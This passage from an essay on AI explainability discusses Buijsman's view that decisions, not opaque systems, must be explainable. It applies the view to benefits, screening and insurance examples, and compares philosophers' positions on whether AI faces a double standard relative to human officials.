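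These arguments about outcomes, like those about autonomy and legitimacy, lead to a demand for explanations. But Buijsman concludes that the decision has to be explainable, while the AI system may not have to be. An institution can use an opaque system if it keeps the system's output sufficiently separate from the decision.

Three examples show how this could work. One AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possibilities to consider and tests to run. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and patients had further tests if either flagged possible cancer. A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that it scores highly. An employee decides the rest without AI advice and can explain any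 refusal.

The insurance arrangement would suit Leila's office. The AI could approve claims, but only an official could refuse one. The official would read the doctor's letter and write to Leila about the 50-metre limit. The arrangement could still be unfair. If the system sent claims from one ethnic group to officials more often, those claimants would wait longer for their money, and no official could tell them why. An official who knew that the system had declined to approve a claim might also look harder for a reason to refuse it. The company in Buijsman's example tries to avoid this by presenting such claims to employees as complicated and in need of human attention.

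Tom's hospital could follow the Swedish example and have a radiologist read the scan separately. Tom would then have two independent opinions before his biopsy, and the radiologist could explain one of them.

DERM resembles the insurance system in that a dermatologist reviews unfavourable results and the machine issues favourable ones alone. But an insurance customer has no reason to contest a payment, even a mistaken one, whereas a patient whom DERM mistakenly clears has good reason to contest the result and doesn't know it. Under Buijsman's approach, a human should also make the favourable decisions when a mistaken one could harm the person who receives it, or there should at least be very good evidence that such mistakes are rare.

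### An official who gives no reasons

If a human official refused Leila's claim in one line and wouldn't say more, anyone who thinks she is owed reasons from an AI system should be able to say whether the official has wronged her too.

| View | Whether the official has wronged Leila | Whether AI faces a stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Maclure | The office has, unless a tribunal or other body can give her reasons | Only if such bodies can't make up for its opacity |
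| Da Silva (on medicine) | A doctor in the same position needs good grounds for a treatment, but needn't know how it works | No |
| Vredenburgh | Yes, because she can't plan or appeal properly | No |
| Pamuk | The government owes the public a justification of the whole system | Partly, because AI is harder to question |
| Grant and colleagues | Perhaps not, if the official considered her claim properly | Only if its opacity prevents proper consideration |
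| Muralidharan and Savulescu | Yes, because she can't see why the refusal is correct | No |
| Buijsman | Yes, because nobody can explain the decision to her | No |

Most of these views reject the double standard by requiring more explanation from both people and AI. Vredenburgh says explicitly that the argument doesn't depend on complaints unique to algorithms, and opens with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom a human bureaucracy arrests and executes without telling him the charge. Anyone who accepts the argument should also object to the unexplained verdict against Richard Taxquet, and to a bank manager who turns down a loan on a hunch, at least if the borrower can't get a loan elsewhere.

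A rule that applies equally to people and AI isn't a double standard just because it is harder for AI to meet. The benefits office could order its officials to write reasons, but the same order would have no effect on an opaque network. Similarly, an eye test for drivers excludes more 80-year-olds than 20-year-olds, but it is fair because every driver needs to see.

How much harder the rule is for AI to meet depends on the kind of reasons it requires. If Leila were entitled to a complete account of what caused the refusal, many officials would fail too, because they may not know how much her accent or a bad morning influenced them. If she is entitled to a justification, an official can provide one by reading her letter and applying the published rule, whether or not an AI system sorted the claims first. The office would still have to compare its refusals regularly, because neither an official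 nor an AI system can be relied on to mention a prejudice.
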